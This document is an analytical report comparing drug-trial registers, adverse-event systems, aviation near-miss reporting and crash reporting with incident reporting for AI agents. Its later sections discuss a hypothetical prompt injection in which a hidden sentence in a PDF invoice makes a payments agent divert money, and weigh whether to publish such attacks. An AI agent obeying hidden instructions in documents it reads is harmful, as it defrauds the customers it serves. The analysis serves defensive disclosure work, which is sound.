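GlaxoSmithKline had already agreed to post summaries of its trials online to settle a lawsuit. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company in June 2004, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and teenagers. The company settled that August for $2.5 million. The settlement also covered its other drugs, including rosiglitazone, a best-selling diabetes drug sold as Avandia.

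The cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski searched those summaries for heart attacks. Their 2007 paper, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, combined 42 trials, most of which had never appeared in a journal. They counted 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. Comparing patients within each trial, they estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval, 3% to 98%). They also found more deaths from heart disease, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

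No single trial could have settled whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, because most were short and recorded very few of them. Doctors' reports of side effects would have been a poor substitute, since heart attacks are common among people with diabetes. The FDA's access to the data did not help the public much either. GlaxoSmithKline had given the agency its own combined analysis in 2006, with an estimated increase in risk of about 31%, but few outsiders noticed until Nissen and Wolski published theirs.

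Other researchers soon disputed the 43% estimate. With only 158 heart attacks in total, it depended on the statistical method. Nissen and Wolski had left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack, since their method could not use them. *Uncertain Effects of Rosiglitazone on the Risk for Myocardial Infarction and Cardiovascular Death* (Diamond, Bax and Kaul, 2007) included such trials and found that several reasonable methods gave smaller increases that were not statistically significant. In 2009 a large trial sponsored by GlaxoSmithKline found no overall rise in deaths or hospital stays from heart and circulatory disease, though it found more heart failure. Critics replied that its doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug.

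Regulators also changed their minds. In 2010 the FDA severely restricted the drug's use, and European regulators suspended it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after outside experts re-examined the 2009 trial.

Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, analyzed individual patient records that GlaxoSmithKline had by then made available. They found a 33% increase in a combined measure of heart attacks, heart failure and deaths. The increase in heart attacks alone was uncertain and smaller than Nissen and Wolski had estimated. The patient records also included heart attacks that were missing from the summaries.

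The register allowed people outside the company to raise a serious question that the published articles could not have answered, and to argue over the answer using the same trials. It did not necessarily expose a dangerous drug, since Nissen and Wolski may well have overestimated the risk of heart attacks. The summaries were enough to start the argument, but researchers needed the patients' records to get much further.

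### Did the published record improve?

In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated their antidepressant study with four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals had published all 15 as positive. They had published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials in the 2022 article. The 2008 article has 3 of 36, or 8%.) Journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 for the newer drugs, compared with 0.10 for the older ones. Because the newer drugs also had smaller effects, the exaggeration fell less in relative terms, from 32% to about 21%.

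The follow-up's list of trials also gives registry numbers, and these fit the idea that registration helped. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a number, and all eight were published in journals, six openly as negative and two in the combined desvenlafaxine article. Six of the seven negative trials without a number were never published. But five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a single company's habits could explain most of the difference.

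Turner and colleagues think it is reasonable to conclude that the new rules played a major role. They also point out that antidepressants had attracted lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, so companies might have become more open without any rules.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) of those published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been in the public register before publication.

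Outcome switching might explain much of the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have reported a success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the earlier rate. Missing studies cannot explain much of the fall, because researchers had published nearly all trials of this size.

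However, Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute also became more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

Of the 25 later trials, 18 began receiving funds before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of them probably started before anyone could have registered them there. Their researchers may still have committed to an outcome before seeing the data, in the register or in a protocol, but these trials are not clear examples of registration in advance.

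A shift to harder outcomes doesn't explain the fall in positive results. Many of the early successes were improvements in blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which are easier to achieve than a reduction in heart attacks or deaths. But among trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks, 7 of the 14 early ones were positive, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones, by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables. More disciplined reporting is a good candidate for the cause, but 55 trials are too few to separate its effect from everything else that happened around 2000.

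Studies in other fields have found no such difference between registered and unregistered trials. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that reports of registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug equally often. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 169 acupuncture trials that specified a primary outcome. The result for that outcome was statistically significant in 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

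These comparisons are weaker evidence against registration than they may seem, because they cover only published trials and would miss the benefit of making unpublished ones visible. Sponsors may also have been quicker to register trials they expected to succeed, as the cancer study suggests. But the comparisons do suggest that a registry number alone doesn't make a report honest. A register exposes missing or altered results only if researchers register trials early, describe the outcomes specifically and know that someone will check, and medicine has had trouble with all three.

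### Entries that came too late

A researcher who registers a trial after seeing the data can write an entry that matches the best result. Anyone who doesn't check the entry's date can then mistake it for a commitment made in advance. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* measures this problem separately, distinguishing entries that were merely late from those made after the researchers could have seen data on the primary outcome.

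Late registration remained common long after the editors adopted their rule. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* that many trials were still unregistered or registered late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials published in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017 to 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them (86%), but 63 of those were registered late. Only 249 (69%) were registered in advance, and the registration rate did not improve significantly over the five years.

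Editors could have rejected papers on trials that were not registered on time, but an editor who does so may lose an interesting article to a rival journal. A researcher who has already treated hundreds of patients also cannot go back and meet the deadline. A deadline works much better if someone enforces it at the start of a study, for example by refusing ethical approval or funding to a trial that has no registry number.

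### Switched outcomes in five leading journals

Even a timely register entry helps against outcome switching only if someone compares it with the article. In 2015 a team at Oxford tested whether editors and reviewers at five leading medical journals did this, by checking every trial the journals published over six weeks. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that tells researchers to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

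*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether 67 trials reported their outcomes as planned. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial began and used the register if it could not find one. It then searched the article and its appendices for each planned outcome. Changes that the trial's authors declared counted as correct reporting, since there are often good reasons to change a plan. The team found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 trials (87%), and in each case it sent the journal a short letter listing the problems.

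| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported as primary | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The 87% figure overstates the problem because it includes any undeclared change, however minor, and most of the changes concerned secondary outcomes. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 20 of the 22 trials needed letters, although the 22 together reported all but one of their primary outcomes correctly. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left at least one planned primary outcome entirely unreported. Authors also added 365 unplanned outcomes without saying so, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues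 did not assess whether any of this had led to a wrong conclusion about a treatment.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%), some only online, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the ones it accepted. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected. Editors do need some discretion, because an article that reports 14 outcomes at equal length is hard to read, but a reader who relies on the journal's endorsement of CONSORT would expect the article to declare the changes, which takes only a sentence.

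Checking each trial also took between one and seven hours, from the first researcher's reading to the final coding, and senior staff repeated the data extraction. Only 29 of the trials had a public protocol dating from before they began, so the team relied on the register entry for the others. The work seems to have been accurate, with two known errors among 756 discrepancies. If entries and results used the same fixed fields, a program could do much of the checking, but someone would still have to decide whether two differently worded outcomes are the same.

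Some journals now avoid the problem by offering Registered Reports, in which an editor reviews a study's question and methods before the research begins and makes a preliminary decision to publish it whatever the result. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, though few of the major medical journals did.

### Results that never arrived

The duty to post results is easier to check than outcome switching, because a program can compare the deadline with the posting date. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and for 2,686 (64%) in total, including late reports. Compliance had not improved since mid-2018.

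Many results were only slightly late. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. A sponsor that reports two months late causes far less harm than one that never reports, but the 41% compliance figure does not distinguish between them. Still, more than a third of the trials had no results in the register.

The odds that a trial complied were also about three times higher for companies than for sponsors outside industry and the US government, such as universities and hospitals. Sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few. A desire to protect sales is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for missing results. Large companies have staff to meet these deadlines, while a professor who runs one trial may not know about them.

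More recent figures suggest that the problem persists. In the spring of 2026, the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. DeVito and colleagues had found 36%, but the two figures do not establish a trend because the FDA did not say what period it had examined, as the law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting still exceeded the one-year limit. In Europe, sponsors post 48% of results within the legal timeframe (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*), and the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

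### Reminders, notices and no fines

The FDA can fine a sponsor that fails to report, but only after sending two notices. The first, called a pre-notice, gives the sponsor 30 days before the agency looks at the trial again. If the agency then decides that the sponsor broke the law, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days to fix the violation. The statute allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day that a violation continues after the second period ends. Both amounts rise with inflation. Even at the original rates, a sponsor that posted its results 100 days after that period ended could owe about $1 million.

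By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices since 2021, and none had led to a civil penalty, according to the news service The Center Square. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listing the notices still showed no fines in July. In October, the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If it sent no other notices after April, the total is now ten.

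Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022, citing the Oxford tracker, that more than $5 billion in fines had gone uncollected. The tracker adds up what the government could have imposed if it had pursued every overdue trial, so the figure measures fines the government has held back from imposing, and nobody owes the money.

The FDA deliberately limited its enforcement. In February 2023, UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, formally asked the agency to step up enforcement, explain its priorities and publish its pre-notices (UAEM, 2023). The agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, saying that enforcement was at its own discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. On March 30, 2026, the FDA took the gentler step of sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

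Whether reminders are enough depends on why the results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) replied that concealment may explain a limited number of cases, but that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible for reporting. Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. Wicks and Clissold work for a law firm that advises such sponsors, so they have an interest in an innocent explanation, but large companies' better reporting record supports their account.

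Duchesnay's case fits their account quite well. In March 2026 the FDA sent the company a warning about a trial of Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in the register's system as recently as June 2022 but had never finished submitting them. A company determined to hide its results is unlikely to have entered them at all. Yet the results stayed out of public view for almost four more years before the warning, and the agency was still writing to the company seven months after it.

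A reminder can fix an oversight like this one with little effort, and the FDA could have sent it automatically in 2022. A sponsor that wants to bury a bad result has little reason to respond to a reminder if it knows no one has ever paid a fine. We can't tell from the number of warnings how many sponsors want to do this. Only 8 of the first 232 pre-notices led to a formal notice, which could mean that nearly everyone complied after the first letter or that the agency rarely sent a second.

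Sponsors do better when the FDA asks for a particular study. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the company does more research, or accepts the company's promise to do it. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 article from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that companies completed this research for nearly nine out of ten of these drugs and published the vast majority of the results. These companies have a product on the market and a continuing relationship with the agency, and both sides know exactly which study is due. The general reporting law covers thousands of trials by sponsors with much less to lose, and for years the FDA left the public count of overdue trials to a university team in Oxford.

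## What adverse-event reporting systems catch and miss

Trial registers help with harms that researchers set out to measure, but even a well-run trial may be too small or too short to reveal a rare side effect. After approval, many more people take the drug, including some who have other illnesses and take other medicines. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm from ordinary use, and similar systems exist for medical devices, aircraft and automated cars. Agent developers have much the same problem, because a pre-launch test covers at most a few hundred scenarios and customers will soon find others.

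### A report's route through the FDA

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with liver failure six weeks after starting a new sleeping pill, and her doctor suspects the pill. The doctor can report the case to the FDA, to the manufacturer or to no one. Reporting is voluntary for US health professionals, as the FDA's Suranjan De explains in *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*, although some vaccine reactions must be reported.

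The federal rule *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug manufacturer to report any event that is both serious and unexpected to the FDA within 15 calendar days of hearing about it. Serious events include death, a hospital stay and lasting disability. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. Liver failure would count as unexpected even if the label mentioned raised liver enzymes, because it is much more severe. The manufacturer reports other adverse events every three months for the first three years after approval, and then once a year.

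A company must report even if it disputes that the drug was the cause, because the rule covers any adverse event associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". Filing a report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm. If a company fails to keep records and report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

The report gives the patient's age and sex, the dose, the dates, any other medicines and whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug. It also includes a short narrative. The FDA's database uses terms from a standard medical dictionary, so staff can count reports of the same condition together even if doctors described it differently.

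The public can see part of what is reported. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. It replaces several databases that together handled about six million reports a year on drugs, devices, food and other products. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch did not change what companies must submit. The names of patients, doctors and hospitals stay private. In a guide for its safety reviewers, the FDA (2024) noted that its public dashboard for drugs also left out the narratives, although it considers reports with detailed narratives the most useful for judging whether a drug caused the harm.

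### How the FDA finds a signal

A signal is evidence that a drug might be causing harm, strong enough to justify a closer look. For most new drugs, FDA reviewers screen incoming reports every week for the first three years. They also use software to search the whole database for drug-event combinations that are reported unusually often, a method called disproportionality analysis.

Suppose the database holds a million reports, of which 1,000 concern the new sleeping pill:

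| | Liver failure | All other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sleeping pill | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the reports on the pill and 1% of the reports on everything else. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (9,990 ÷ 999,000) = 4

A ratio of 4 is a good reason to read the 40 reports. It does not mean that the pill makes liver failure four times as likely, because the table includes only people with a reported problem.

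The ratio is unreliable when there are few reports. One report of a rare event on a rarely used drug can produce a very high ratio, so the FDA's routine software adjusts such results towards 1. In an example from the FDA's white paper on data mining, a ratio of 10,000 based on one report shrinks to a score close to 1.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If a television programme about nightmares prompts another 4,000 users of the pill to report bad dreams, liver failure then accounts for 40 of 5,000 reports, or 0.8%. The ratio drops from 4 to 0.8, even though the pill is no less dangerous.

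The method works best when reviewers can compare two drugs for similar patients. Doctors had used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably for more than 60 years to treat children with an overactive thyroid. The database showed strong signals of severe liver injury in children for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole, and doctors now largely avoid propylthiouracil. The reports can also contain a warning that nobody has looked for. Researchers who later mined the FDA's device database found that it could have revealed fractures in the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, in March 2006, ten months before the FDA's traditional methods did.

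### Why a count is not a rate

The 40 reports of liver failure could be alarming or trivial, depending on how many people take the pill. With 20,000 users, one user in 500 has a reported liver failure. With four million users, it is one in 100,000. Neither figure is the true risk, because some cases go unreported. Roughly,

reports = users × risk per user × share of cases reported.

The database supplies only the number of reports. If reports double in a year, sales may have doubled, a bad batch may have doubled the risk, or a law firm may have advertised for clients. De lists media attention and class action lawsuits among the things that affect reporting.

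The FDA can use commercial prescription data to estimate how many people take a drug. It calls the number of reports divided by the number of prescriptions a reporting ratio, and tells its reviewers not to treat this as an incidence rate. Some users would also have fallen ill without the drug. If a side effect is rare in the general population, a few well-described cases may be enough to implicate the drug, but reports are far less useful for common problems such as heart attacks, which were at issue in the rosiglitazone dispute.

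### Most side effects go unreported

Researchers estimate the share of side effects that get reported by searching intensively for them in a hospital or a group of general practices, then checking how many reached the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

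Multiplying every count by 17, since 6% is about a seventeenth, would not reliably correct for this. Underreporting ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, so the right multiplier could easily be anywhere from about 6 to 50, and it differs between drugs. Underreporting was high even for serious reactions, with a median of 85% among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Some general practice studies found better reporting of serious reactions, but in hospital studies the median underreporting rate for them was still 95%.

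These studies are at least twenty years old, and nobody has a precise current figure for under-reporting. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, a recent analysis, describes the extent as unknown and still cites an estimate from 2006.

Doctors' reasons for not reporting are mostly mundane. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of under-reporting. Ignorance, such as not knowing what to report or where, came up in 86% of the studies, lethargy, which includes lack of time, in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. These are shares of studies, not of doctors, so they show only roughly how much each reason matters. They suggest that legal protection alone would not fix under-reporting, and that a short form might help considerably.

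### Device reports that came late or stayed hidden

Medical device makers have staff to report adverse events, and the law generally requires them to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

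According to BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports (14%) were demonstrably late, and two-thirds of those came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

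Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could deal with much of the problem by pursuing them. The worst offenders for missing trial results, by contrast, were small sponsors who may not have known the rules. MedTech Dive reported that Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters and further enforcement, and thought that weak enforcement might lead manufacturers to think the FDA tolerates lateness.

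The study relied on the manufacturers' own dates and could measure lateness only in reports that eventually arrived, so it left out any company that never reported an injury.

For about two decades, the FDA kept many device reports from the public. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, it let some manufacturers file periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports in its public database, MAUDE. The agency said this made its internal review more efficient, which is plausible when one more report of a familiar fault adds little. But the public could not see the separate database that held the summaries. KFF Health News revealed in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016. Manufacturers still had to report deaths in MAUDE, but not injuries. In the first nine months of 2018, the programme received more than 190,000 injury reports,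 according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*.

After the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a surgical stapler malfunction, he had to survey other surgeons to find out how common the problem was. More than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database* reports that the FDA received over 56,000 reports of stapler malfunctions from 2011 through 2018. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that breast implant makers had submitted more than 350,000 apparent injuries in summary form.

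The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released more than six million of the old reports. The FDA says it still accepts summaries of some malfunctions, but these now go into the public database and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. That seems a sensible compromise. Summaries save time, and the old ones did harm mainly because they covered injuries and the public could not read them.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

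In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

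NASA's analysts read each report and may call the person who sent it. They then remove identifying details and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. If a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the people responsible for it.

The FAA also offers limited protection from penalties. It will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for a violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no other recent violations. The FAA may still put the violation on record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates accidents and names the airline in its published findings.

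The system gets pilots to describe how they misread an instrument or misheard a controller, which almost nobody would volunteer in public. But a passenger cannot use the reports to compare airlines, and nobody can use them to calculate how often an error happens, because reporting is voluntary.

This protection from penalties applies to individuals, and the case for extending it to companies is weaker. A pilot who reports a mistake gains little except safety and a clean licence, but a company that could erase a penalty by reporting might come to use reports as a routine way to avoid punishment. Engineers at an agent developer are more like the pilots. They may know of a near miss that their managers would rather forget, and a confidential channel outside the company would let them report it.

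### Crash reports with company names

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took nearly the opposite approach. Its 2021 order, described in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or cars with driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed but a person must supervise. A crash qualifies only if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA publishes the data under the companies' names.

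Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. For years, the public could read Waymo's narratives but not Tesla's, which were redacted. A reader could learn that a Tesla had hit something and how fast it was going, but not how the crash happened. In a report on an AI agent that read a hidden instruction, the equivalent redaction would remove the instruction and the steps the agent took after reading it.

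NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, whereas many reports were previously due within one. They must report any crash in which someone died or went to hospital, the car struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed. If none of those things happened but the car had to be towed, the crash now needs a prompt report only if the car was self-driving. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that under-report.

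The order's long-term future is less settled. When it was still due to expire in April 2026, NHTSA announced that it would propose a rule to make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the agency was instead seeking approval to reinstate the order's data collection, with changes, for another three years.

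### When the honest company looks worst

NHTSA's first data release, in 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had reported 273 of them and Honda 90. These counts could not be used to tell whether Tesla's cars were more or less dangerous than Honda's, though many headlines treated them as a safety ranking. Tesla had a large number of cars using such systems, and those cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The release also gave no figures for miles driven with the systems on.

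Voluntary reporting makes this problem worse. Suppose one agent developer has 100 incidents, searches its records carefully and publishes 80, while a rival has 200, barely searches and publishes 10. Customers who compare the published numbers will choose the rival, and the careful developer's managers may reasonably ask why they are paying for the search. Anthropic took this risk when it went through its test records in July 2026.

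Openness can also create legal risks. Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators* warns that the FDA's new dashboard gives companies a better way to watch for safety problems but also gives plaintiffs' experts a new tool. The drug rule states that a report is not an admission, which helps somewhat but doesn't stop a lawyer from finding the report.

Keeping reports confidential would protect careless developers as well as honest ones and leave buyers with nothing to compare. Making everyone report reduces the penalty for honesty without those drawbacks, provided that companies fear being caught if they stay silent. A regulator can punish an incomplete report, as NHTSA did in 2024, when Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty after its early reports of a crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Requiring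 companies to publish how they search for incidents would also help, because readers could tell whether a company with a clean record had looked for any.

### Who would notice a diverted payment

If a hidden instruction diverts one of the building firm's payments, the bookkeeper, like the doctor with the liver patient, is busy and has no obligation to report it. The developer holds the records but has no reason to look at that payment.

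The drug rule suggests a way to connect the two. A complaint from any source would start the developer's reporting period, whether or not the developer accepted that its agent was at fault. Under the drug rule, a distributor can also meet its duty by sending reports of serious adverse events within five days to the company that holds the drug's approval, which then reports to the FDA. A firm that builds an agent on a rented model could have a similar arrangement with the model's developer, so that each fraud would be reported exactly once.

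Agent developers also have an advantage over drug companies, which cannot search their other patients for the same liver injury after one report. After one complaint, a developer could search its records for the same hidden sentence in other customers' invoices, if its contracts and privacy law allowed this.

Near misses matter as much here as in aviation. About 65% of the device reports that Everhart and colleagues studied were malfunctions with no death or injury, but most of California's incident categories for AI require actual harm. If an agent tries to change a supplier's bank details and a bookkeeper notices, nobody loses money, but the next customer may be less alert. The developer should report that case individually, because only luck or a watchful person prevented the loss. Instructions that a filter blocked before the agent acted on them are much less informative, and there may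 be millions of them, so published monthly totals would be enough.

Comparing incident counts also requires usage data. Suppose one developer reports 12 diverted payments out of three million, and another 4 out of 100,000. The first has three times as many incidents, but its rate is 4 per million payments, compared with 40 per million for the second. Counting users instead of payments would be a poor substitute, because one customer may pay two invoices a week and another two thousand. The figures should also separate payments that a person approved from those the agent made alone.

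When an agent runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can count these payments almost exactly, while the FDA has to estimate drug use from prescriptions. A developer that considers its sales figures secret could publish rounded numbers, which would still be precise enough to distinguish a rate of 4 per million from one of 40.

The number of incidents would remain the weak point, since it includes only those that someone noticed. A developer could estimate the rest the way researchers estimated under-reporting of side effects. It could take a large random sample of past payments, pick out those sent to an account the supplier had never used before, and ask the customers about each one. If that turned up ten frauds and customers had reported only two of them, the developer's published rate would probably be several times too low.

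## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Suppose the developer finds, in its search of past payments, a sentence that reliably redirects money when fraudsters hide it in a PDF invoice. Any fraudster who reads the report can copy the sentence if the developer publishes it. But if the developer tells nobody, the building firm will keep letting its agent pay invoices unsupervised, and other developers whose agents have the same weakness won't know to look for it.

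People who favour secrecy argue that publishing an attack gives it to criminals who could not have found it themselves. People who favour publication reply that capable criminals will find the attack anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from those who could fix the weakness or avoid it. Each argument is right in some circumstances.

### Swire's model

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) separates how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. The legal scholar Peter Swire uses this distinction to reconcile the programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the American slogan from the Second World War that loose lips sink ships. The distinction gives four cases, shown here with examples for the payments agent.

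| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: an old attack that everyone knows | Open source: the success rate with payment approval on and off |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the exact rule a filter uses to spot hidden text | Information sharing: a new attack that works on many developers' agents |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but will walk around it the next time and can tell others where it is. Attackers can usually probe software many times easily, so its hidden defenses don't stay hidden for long. A defender can restore some of the surprise by changing them between attacks.

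The programmer Dave Aitel thought this understated the case against secrecy, because an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on someone else's system (their exchange is in Aitel (2004), *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Both are partly right about agents. A fraudster can subscribe to the payments agent and practise on it for weeks, but cannot see which suppliers the building firm has approved or how large a payment its agent may make on its own. The firm should keep those settings private, whatever the developer publishes.

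Swire also distinguishes the pit from a hidden camera, because an attacker can walk past a camera many times without learning that it is there. Some of an agent's safeguards are similarly hard to detect. If the developer quietly reviews suspicious payments the next morning, a fraudster who subscribes to the agent to practise attacks may never discover what triggers a review, so publishing the trigger would reveal something that repeated attacks would not.

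Swire argues that disclosure helps most when there are many defenders, no way to inform them without also informing attackers, and nobody who can order them all to adopt a fix. The developer of a hosted agent can change the software for everyone at once, which is closer to the military case. But only customers can decide to restrict their own agents, and a warning sent to 10,000 subscribers will also reach any fraudster among them.

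*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that the model ranks each effect as high or low, without numbers. The model therefore can't settle the hardest case, in which publication helps both attackers and defenders a lot.

### A break-even point

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a few fraudsters already know about the hidden sentence. They send 50 altered invoices a month to the agent's customers, 10% of them work, and each success costs the customer $40,000. The customers' expected loss is

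50 × 0.10 × $40,000 = $200,000 a month.

If the developer keeps the weakness secret, it feels little pressure and takes 12 months to fix it. The total loss is $2.4 million.

If the developer publishes everything immediately, more fraudsters learn the trick and the number of attacks triples to 150 a month. Customers lose $600,000 a month, but they also complain, and the developer fixes the weakness in three months. The total loss is $1.8 million, a quarter less than without publication.

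In this example, secrecy leaves customers exposed for four times as long, so publication reduces losses if it increases the rate of attacks less than fourfold.

Some customers will also protect themselves. If half of them turn on payment approval as soon as they read the warning, and approval stops the fraud, the loss with publication falls to $900,000. The number of attacks could then rise eightfold before publication did more harm than good. In general, publication reduces losses if

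m × (T₁ ÷ T₀) × (1 − r) < 1,

where m is the factor by which publication multiplies attacks, T₁ and T₀ are the months of exposure with and without publication, and r is the share of successful attacks that customers' precautions prevent.

The result depends on how quickly the developer would have fixed the weakness without publication. If the fix would have taken four months, and customers take no precautions, publication helps only if attacks rise by less than a third.

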